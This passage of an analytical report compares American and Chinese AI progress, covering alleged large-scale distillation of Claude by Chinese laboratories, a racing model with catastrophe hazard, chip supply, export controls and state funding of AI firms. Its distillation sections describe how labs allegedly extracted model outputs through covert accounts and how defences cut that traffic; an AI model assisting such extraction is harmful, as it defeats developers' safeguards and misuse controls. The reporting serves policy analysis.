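Anthropic's September figures were much larger and covered seven laboratories. The biggest campaign was Alibaba's, which reached nearly three million exchanges a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The September counts for the other companies in this table come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

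| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The increase may partly reflect better detection, and the counts cover different periods. Some of the later traffic was also of a different kind. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers as training data.

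American security agencies went further on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, accuses six companies of such campaigns, calls distillation the "core" of their development strategy, and says the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, because that sum leaves out the cost of producing the data DeepSeek allegedly took. DeepSeek had said in its report that the sum covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

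### What Chinese laboratories answer

The Chinese government rejects the accusations as unfounded. It points out that many AI companies use distillation and accuses the United States of wanting an AI monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It has also threatened countermeasures if the US government uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

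Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek gave its most specific answer when Nature published its R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had learnt from web pages, some containing text written by other companies' AI. That answer covers R1, not the campaigns that Anthropic describes in 2026. Anthropic claims that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the claim.

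### How much distillation contributes

Large-scale distillation probably took place. OpenAI, Anthropic and the security agencies all describe it, and Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of its findings. But the evidence that ties accounts to companies, such as network addresses and account records, is mostly private. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested.

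The dates in the agencies' advisory are also inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that. Two of the eight, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't exist even by mid-2025. DeepSeek may have used the eight for later versions, but it couldn't have used them to train the original R1, the model that made the company famous.

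Even accurate counts would not show how much distillation improved the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It competes with these laboratories, supports export controls, and uses the claim to argue that Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed. Anthropic therefore has a reason to prefer a high estimate, though it may still be right.

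The best public evidence of what distillation can do comes from an experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek trained one copy of a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It trained another copy by distillation, using about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by R1. On hard competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47 per cent, the second 73 and R1 itself 80.

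Learning from a stronger model clearly worked better than practising alone, and it needed far fewer examples than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But the student model still performed worse than its teacher, as Gan's equation predicts. The experiment used a fairly small model, so a laboratory's largest model may benefit less.

A laboratory can also distil only models it can access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that just one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the stronger Mythos class. Z.ai reportedly tried Fable, found it better defended and turned to the older Opus 4.6. A follower that learns from an older model has less to gain than the full gap to the frontier suggests. However, the advisory accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July,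 only weeks after Fable 5 appeared, so any such data probably went into the last stages of training.

Anthropic's new defences could eventually show how much distillation matters. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence, based on the company's own measurements, that the defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that they mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which is the most useful part for training.

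In the constant-speed example, a cut of this size in all diffusion would lengthen catch-up from 12 months to between 25 and 29. If distillation were half of diffusion, catch-up would take about 16 months. The true effect should be smaller in both cases. Followers can switch to other American models. They can also buy records of ordinary customers' conversations with Claude, which Anthropic can hardly prevent. Training also rarely benefits equally from each extra example, so a laboratory that loses 90 per cent of its data may lose much less than 90 per cent of what it would have learnt.

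Chinese models did seem to slip further behind in November, and Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with the tighter defences. But the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time, and Reuters attributed delays at Z.ai to the chip shortage. Because both changes came within a few weeks of each other, we can't tell from the slowdown how much effect either one had.

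### Original Chinese work

Chinese laboratories have also produced methods that they could not have copied from an American model's answers. Such answers reveal little about how a model's internal calculations are arranged, which is the subject of DeepSeek's best-known work. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, introduced a compressed form of the working memory that a language model keeps while it reads and writes. DeepSeek reported that this cut the memory needed by 93 per cent compared with its previous model, which makes long conversations much cheaper to run. Outsiders can examine the method because the company published the paper and the model's weights.

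DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, draws heavily on earlier research at Google. DeepSeek divided the model into many more, smaller parts than usual and found a new way to spread the work evenly among them. It also did most of V3's training with less precise numbers, which saves memory and time.

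R1 is stronger evidence of original research on reasoning. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it worked examples. Its score on the competition problems rose from 16 to 71 per cent during this training. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley soon reproduced the basic effect in a much smaller model. American text in V3's original training data may have helped R1-Zero start from a good position, but that alone seems unlikely to have produced the later improvement.

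These methods show that Chinese laboratories do a meaningful amount of their own research, but not how fast it progresses, because a paper describes one improvement and a leading model combines hundreds. The work on efficiency may also be partly a response to the chip shortage, since a company with fewer chips has more reason to save memory.

### Knowledge that flows back

American developers also learn from Chinese ones. In early 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and rewards those that are better than the group's average. The method removes the need for a second large model to judge the first. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the chipmaker Nvidia have both used GRPO to train models.

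Some American companies train their models on the output of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. This differs from using false accounts to reach a closed model, because Moonshot had given away K2.5's weights, but Thinking Machines still saved itself some of the work.

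OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose which published methods they use, so outsiders can't tell how much the strongest American models draw on Chinese research. Gan's equation has no term for knowledge that flows from the follower to the leader. If that flow is substantial, the leader's speed depends partly on the follower, and the equation understates the follower's contribution.

### Why fast catch-up is weak evidence of innovation

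Two countries could both trail the leader by six months and advance at the leader's speed, even if one borrowed 80 per cent of its progress and the other borrowed none. Their benchmark scores would look the same, although the second would be producing five times as much original progress. Fast catch-up alone therefore doesn't show that the follower has the better system for innovation.

Borrowing can make a follower look like the faster innovator. In the equation, a follower speeds up after falling far behind because it has more to borrow. That matches the spring and summer of 2026, when Chinese models halved the American lead on Epoch AI's index in 12 weeks. But a few strong releases could produce the same pattern without any borrowing, so the pattern doesn't prove that borrowing caused the gain.

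A lasting lag is equally weak evidence that the follower is bad at research. Anthropic, in an essay on who will lead in AI by 2028, says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Distillation would explain some of that closeness, and so would unusually efficient research. Comparing how innovative the two systems are would require knowing how much original progress each makes with its chips, money and people.

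Methods that competitors adopt are better evidence of original research than benchmark scores, since a method copied from those competitors would not be new to them. DeepSeek produced several such methods while its founder's hedge fund was paying for the research. Its record is a reason to take Chinese innovation seriously, but it gives little support to the idea that state planning was behind that innovation.

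## Money and chips: private spending against state-backed supply

China's large technology companies are spending about a fifth as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as their American counterparts, and US export controls limit which chips they can buy. Both shortages slow Chinese laboratories. The shortage of money may be a weakness of China's economic system, but the US government deliberately created much of the chip shortage.

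### How money turns into speed

Laboratories use compute first for many small experiments to find out which ideas work, and then for long training runs that combine the best ideas in a new model. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas at once and finish training sooner. If the new model is better, more customers pay for it, and the revenue makes investors more willing to fund the next purchase of chips.

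Extra compute brings diminishing returns. Under Gan's assumption that research speed doubles when compute quadruples, a laboratory with five times as much compute does research only about 2.2 times as fast. Serving customers also takes chips away from research. Tencent said in late 2025 that it was giving its own projects priority over cloud customers, which held back the growth of its cloud business, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

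American laboratories earn far more from their models than Chinese ones. The research firm Rhodium Group found that all of China's AI models together had annual recurring revenue of about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. According to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), AI revenue covers less than 8 per cent of what 13 listed Chinese companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. They must fund the rest from other businesses, such as games and online shopping, or from lenders and shareholders.

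American companies are also spending more than they earn. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In the same quarter, Tencent's was minus 69 billion yuan and Alibaba's minus 34.5 billion yuan.

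Investors can therefore stop the process in either country. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that shares in Z.ai and MiniMax have fallen to about a tenth of their highs. Anthropic has since listed too, and its shares fell below the offer price within days.

### What the spending totals leave out

Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. These totals cover venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They exclude takeovers, stock market listings and what firms such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own laboratories and data centres.

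These figures also leave out China's government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Adding that average to China's total for 2025 would lower the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14. The 2025 ratio is also unusually high because American investment rose by 160 per cent that year and Chinese investment by 32 per cent. From 2013 to 2025, private investors put less than six times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones.

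Capital spending is a better guide to compute, since most of the recent increase pays for chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. Rhodium expects the 13 Chinese companies it covers to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), about twice their 2025 total.

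Each count omits a large company. ByteDance isn't among Rhodium's 13 companies because it isn't publicly traded. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports a later increase that would bring the budget to at least 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. The American count omits SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion. Including both companies hardly changes the ratio.

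| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 4% |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion (four companies) | $139 billion (13 companies) | about 19% |
| The same, with SpaceX and ByteDance | about $818 billion | about $169 billion | about 21% |
| Annual revenue from AI models | about $107 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | about $10.7 billion (all models) | about 10% |

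The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. For example, OpenAI may use an investor's money to pay a cloud company for compute, and the cloud company's new data centre counts as capital spending.

Chinese companies are not obviously less willing to invest than American ones. Tencent and Google each spent about 40 per cent of their third-quarter revenue on infrastructure, though Google's revenue is much larger and Tencent's figure was unusually high because it paid for some computing power in advance. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that capital spending over the four quarters to June rose by 30 per cent at the big Chinese cloud companies and by 76 per cent at the American ones. China's spending surge came late, and Tencent expects its own spending to stay near the peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

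### Why private laboratories race

Rivalry can make a laboratory put more of its compute into research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that can already automate the engineering work in machine learning and are working towards an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

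Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three laboratories would destroy the value of all three. Delay lowers the danger because it leaves more time for safety research. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). V is the reduction in H from one more month of delay.

A laboratory counts only its own share of that benefit, V/N, where N is the number of laboratories. By waiting, it loses r, the monthly cost of receiving its profits later, and some of its chance of winning the prize. It stops speeding up when the two sides balance:

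V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ is how much a head start matters. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent, π at one half and κ at 0.075. At that value of κ, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Multiplying both sides by N gives V = 8.25 per cent. A racing laboratory will therefore accept another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.083.

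A common rule would set one research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff. Some laboratory will win the prize whatever the pace, so the prize is no longer a reason to go faster, and the condition becomes V = r, or 0.25 per cent. The three would then put 0.06 per cent of their compute into capability research instead of 50 per cent, and the journey would take 69 months instead of 18.

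The journey time T follows from the research share x, in per cent:

e^(γT) = 1 + √(50/x) × (e^(18γ) − 1)

The constant γ, about 0.058, is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent increases the time required only from 18 months to 22. Even a share of 0.06 per cent is eventually enough, because compute doubles every six months.

Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from the model, and then chooses κ so that racing laboratories put half their compute into research. The 69 months depend heavily on another figure from the scenario, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance were 25 per cent, the common rule would allow a research share of 0.72 per cent, and by the formula above the journey would take about 48 months. The result is therefore that, if development is very dangerous and a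 head start is valuable, competing companies will go much faster than they would choose to go together.

Gan also leaves out the link between revenue and compute. In the model, income from customers doesn't affect the laboratories' choices, and their compute grows at the same rate whatever they do. The model therefore covers pressure from rivals but not the advantage of being able to raise more money. The speed doesn't depend on private ownership itself, because a government that ordered its laboratory to spend half its compute on research would also need 18 months.

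Adding rivals speeds up progress in this model: two laboratories take about 28 months, while four take under 15. But each added laboratory brings its own chips, whereas China's many laboratories compete for a limited supply. If ten equal laboratories divided a fixed stock of chips, each would still do research at about a third of the speed of a single laboratory that had them all, because of diminishing returns. Competition may therefore make Chinese companies try harder but leave each with too few chips.

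Chinese laboratories also publish more of their work. Gan finds that if all laboratories shared every finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Actual releases are delayed and omit much of the underlying research, so Chinese companies still have a reason to race.

### Chips from Huawei and SMIC

Private investors are often reluctant to fund chip factories, which cost billions and can take years to earn a profit. The Chinese government has therefore set up three national chip funds, with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Together they hold less than the 13 companies in Rhodium's count expect to spend in 2026 alone, but they support factories, tools and materials that those companies might not fund. The United States also subsidises chip-making, with $39 billion for factories under the CHIPS Act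 of 2022.

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. It relies mainly on SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer in Shanghai, to make the most advanced ones. The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, sell them to China, so SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

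Reliable production figures are scarce. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. More recently, Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* reported that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to keep up with demand and that SMIC had found it hard to expand.

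Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, will be much weaker than Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware lists the Huawei chip at 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, and Rubin at 50,000 trillion when running models. Rubin has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so for some of that work Rubin's practical advantage may be closer to fivefold than 25-fold.

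Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, while the competing Nvidia system has 72 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's system was better on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. However, Huawei's system used about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's.

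Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips in 2025, after officials encouraged it to use them. The attempt failed and delayed the model, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek is still moving to Huawei hardware, which requires adapting software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

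Other companies use domestic chips for part of their work. Tencent told investors in November 2026 that its cloud business mainly ran finished models on Chinese chips, but that training the next generation needed more computing power (HeadTopics, *Tencent Q3 Revenue Misses Estimates*). Alibaba says customers in Hong Kong and Macau use its own T-Head chips to train and run models (HK01, *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心*, 2026), but that doesn't show that the chips can train a frontier model.

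The Chinese government has pushed companies towards domestic suppliers. In August 2025 it warned them against buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American rules. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. ByteDance then gave domestic chips a larger share of its 2026 budget, partly to follow the government's wishes and partly to reduce its exposure to American restrictions.

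American rules are now having a similar effect. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (December 2026) reported that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 spending away from Nvidia. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget. The extra orders should help Huawei and its Chinese competitors pay to develop better chips, but factory capacity will still limit production in the short term.

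### Electricity

Electricity is China's clearest advantage in building data centres. In 2024, the country generated more than twice as much as the United States and added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity. Stanford's index also places China ahead in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Alibaba plans to have 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, about twice the power that New York City uses in a summer heatwave.

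Plentiful electricity partly compensates for poor chips, because a company that can afford the power can run more of them, but only if factories can make enough. The United States currently has 5,427 data centres in which to put AI chips, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That count includes both small and large sites, so it probably doesn't accurately measure the difference in compute.

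### Export controls since 2022

The US government introduced its first broad chip export controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the tools to make them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The limits depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

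The next rules, in October 2023, replaced the connection-speed test with one based on computing power relative to a chip's size. They also covered more tools and extended licensing to 43 countries through which Chinese buyers might obtain chips, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the H20. In December 2024 the US government tightened controls on chip-making equipment again and extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need.

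In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world. Countries without an exemption could import the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

The Trump administration instead relaxed the controls on direct sales to China in January 2026. Officials had refused most applications to export advanced chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required them to judge each application separately. The rule covered Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. It also capped shipments of each product to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

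Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to import. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and sell computing time to a Chinese laboratory. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel discussed how widespread this had become. He described ByteDance as one of Oracle's biggest cloud customers and estimated that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years.

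A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power, which equals about 750 H100 chips. The limit applies worldwide, and an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work between linked data centres.

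Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also limits which chip designers can use foreign factories without a licence. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to avoid SMIC's shortage by having their chips made abroad. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider licence applications case by case.

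### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next large model, GLM-5.5. Unnamed sources cited in the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times) partly blame the delay on better American defences against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but one source said the new chip rule could push it into early 2027 or later.

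The rule is unlikely to have caused much of the delay by the end of November. It had been in force for only about a week, and it gives data centres already serving Chinese customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, so its work had not stopped.

Moonshot depends more on rented chips because it prefers foreign providers for training. According to a person familiar with its operations, it usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. In that case, which may not happen, its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is trying to rent chips in Europe, but the 12-million-unit limit applies there too.

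### How fast China would be with equal chips

Because export controls restrict only China, a fair comparison of the two systems depends on what Chinese laboratories would have achieved with the same access to chips as American ones. Nobody can observe that, so estimates rely on models or on the judgment of people in the industry.

In Gan's model, having only 15 to 20 per cent of America's research compute would slow Chinese laboratories' own research to about 39 to 45 per cent of the speed they could reach with equal compute. Rhodium puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, but that isn't a direct measure of research compute, because some Chinese spending buys weaker chips and money spent renting chips abroad may not count as capital spending.

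Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the American controls would slow AI development but that domestic suppliers would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). His forecast may be too optimistic, because he has a reason to reassure shareholders and Nvidia's chips are improving as well. Even so, the controls may give the United States a temporary lead while making the Chinese chip industry stronger.

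Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks limited financing will probably matter more than chip controls in the long run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2026, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." Two years earlier, he had said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The growing cost of frontier models may explain the change.

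Export controls could account for some of Chinese companies' lack of money. A cloud company without enough chips can't serve every customer who wants to pay, so the controls reduce its revenue as well as its compute. Financing may be the tighter limit, as Wright argues, but that isn't necessarily a failure of the Chinese system.

The narrowing of the gap doesn't show that the controls failed. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in October 2022, and that by July 2026 it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article, and is one of the companies whose new models prompted the second estimate. The measured lag fell less, from 14 months in May 2024 to about five in July 2026. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips and rent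 better ones during that time, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

If the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories, then with equal access to chips those laboratories would lag by less than the observed six or seven months, unless the shortage has also made them more inventive.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient

DeepSeek's V3 is the best evidence that limited access to chips pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. To cope with the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size, but no independent test has confirmed this.

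Efficiency is worth pursuing even without a chip shortage. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most of that period was before the export controls, and American laboratories did much of the work. They can also adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and run them on more chips than DeepSeek has.

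The chip shortage probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, but there is little sign that it made them faster overall. DeepSeek lost time on a failed training run with Huawei chips, and Moonshot is looking for more Nvidia chips to rent, which suggests it doesn't expect to progress faster without them.

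## What the Chinese state adds and what it costs

State support has probably made some Chinese AI companies more productive. But the best evidence comes from facial recognition, where companies need data that the police hold, whereas developers of language models mostly need chips, engineers and text. Studies of government investment funds and subsidies give weaker or less favourable results. Political control also hinders laboratories, though nobody has measured how many months it adds to their work.

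### Police contracts and camera data

When a Chinese police force hires a company to match faces in street video, the company gets access to footage that it couldn't collect itself. It can then use what it learns in products for shops and other private customers. A 2018 contract from Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether this access leads companies to make more commercial software. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then compared 387 companies whose first police contract came from an area with many high-resolution cameras per resident with 532 whose first came from an area with few. Both groups gained a government customer,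 so the comparison removes much of the effect of money, prestige and official contacts.

The researchers counted new products in the government's software register. The table shows the change after a company's first police contract.

| Years since the contract | Added commercial products, areas with few cameras | Extra commercial products, areas with many cameras | Extra government products, areas with many cameras |
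|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

After three years, companies in the camera-rich areas had gained 1.9 more commercial products than the others (margin of error about 0.8 to 2.9), equal to 20.2 per cent of what police contractors had typically produced beforehand. By this estimate, the extra data accounts for about a quarter of those companies' commercial growth after the contract. The rest may come from other benefits of the contract, or from growth that would have happened anyway.

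The two groups were on similar paths before their contracts, which supports the view that the data made the difference. The result also held when the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be worth most, or contracts from a company's home province. But they couldn't observe the data each company received, only the number of cameras nearby. They also counted products without measuring their quality, and their text classifier identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 per cent of the time.

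*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments buy more facial recognition for police after unrest. According to *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), the data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, and purchases jumped in the quarter after an incident. The researchers could not directly measure whether the technology then reduced protest, but they found that weather that usually makes protest more likely had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition.

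Companies that won contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the following two years than before. This is higher than the earlier study's 20.2 per cent because it includes the effect of everything that came with a contract, including the money, while the earlier figure isolates the value of extra data. The contractors also became more likely to export, and the researchers found no detectable harm to companies without contracts, which suggests police demand added to innovation rather than just moving it between companies. In a 2021 version of their first paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned that a surveillance state's demand can also distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses.

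### Whether the results apply to language models

The economists' own model helps to show when a government contract would benefit a laboratory that builds language models. It describes a company's commercial output, q, as

q = F(d_g, d_p, s, n)

Here d_g is government data, d_p is private data, s is whatever serves both government and commercial customers, such as tools for managing data, and n is the staff and equipment left for commercial work. A government contract increases d_g and perhaps s but reduces n. In facial recognition, the gain outweighed the loss. In the model, a contract could also bring no gain if private data is a good substitute for government data, or a net loss if government work uses too much of the firm's staff and equipment.

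Language models look like a much less favourable case. They learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code, which a company can collect without a police contract. Chips are scarce, and a chip running a model for a ministry can't also train the next one. A contract would therefore add little to d_g and could noticeably reduce n.

One part of the mechanism may still apply. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), David Yang, one of the economists, suggests that companies benefited because the same algorithm could serve police and commercial customers. A language model is even more adaptable, but laboratories usually train a general model first and sell it to government offices afterwards, so the government benefits from commercial research more than the reverse.

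The later history of the facial-recognition companies also suggests that their advantage did not carry over to language models. SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk were the best-known Chinese AI start-ups of the late 2010s, and all four supplied the police. SenseTime still develops its own models, but none of the four is among China's leading language-model laboratories. American sanctions may be a reason, since the US government put all four on its trade blacklist in 2019 and 2020. The facial-recognition boom did train people who later moved on, including Yan Junjie, who worked at SenseTime before founding MiniMax.

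Government data could matter more in other fields. Beraja and his co-authors mention health records and satellite images, which states hold in large quantities and private companies can't easily replace. A Chinese laboratory with access to hospital data might build a better medical model, but that wouldn't necessarily make its general model stronger.

### Government venture capital

China's government guidance funds put most of their money into other funds, not directly into companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces $184 billion in AI investment from 1,863 government funds, through up to four layers of intermediate funds, to 9,623 companies, an average of about $19 million per company. DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its first outside funding round, so the average state investment is far too small to pay for a frontier laboratory.

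At the time of investment, the companies that private funds chose had produced about three times as much AI software as those that government funds chose. The government-backed companies then grew by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, faster than the privately backed ones, but still produced less in total.

The low starting point makes that growth look more impressive than it is. If a government-backed company goes from two products to 12, it has grown by 500 per cent. A privately backed company that goes from six to 24 has grown by only 300 per cent, but it has added 18 products to the first company's 10.

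Still, the companies that received state money did much better than those that received none, which is hard to explain if officials simply wasted it or gave it to their friends. This doesn't prove that the money caused the growth, because officials may have chosen companies that would have done well anyway. The researchers caution that nobody has established whether the returns justify the cost. Their definition of an AI company, based on keywords such as "big data" and "robotics", also covers about 1.4 million Chinese firms, very few of which train large language models.

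State investment may also attract private money. Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both, about 71 per cent got government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought a stake directly than when the money had come through another fund, especially if the company had little software to show. The economists suggest that private investors treat the government's choice as useful information, perhaps about which companies will fit future policy. But government funds may simply tend to invest at an earlier stage, in which case they would often come first even if private investors ignored them.

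### Why good investors avoid state money

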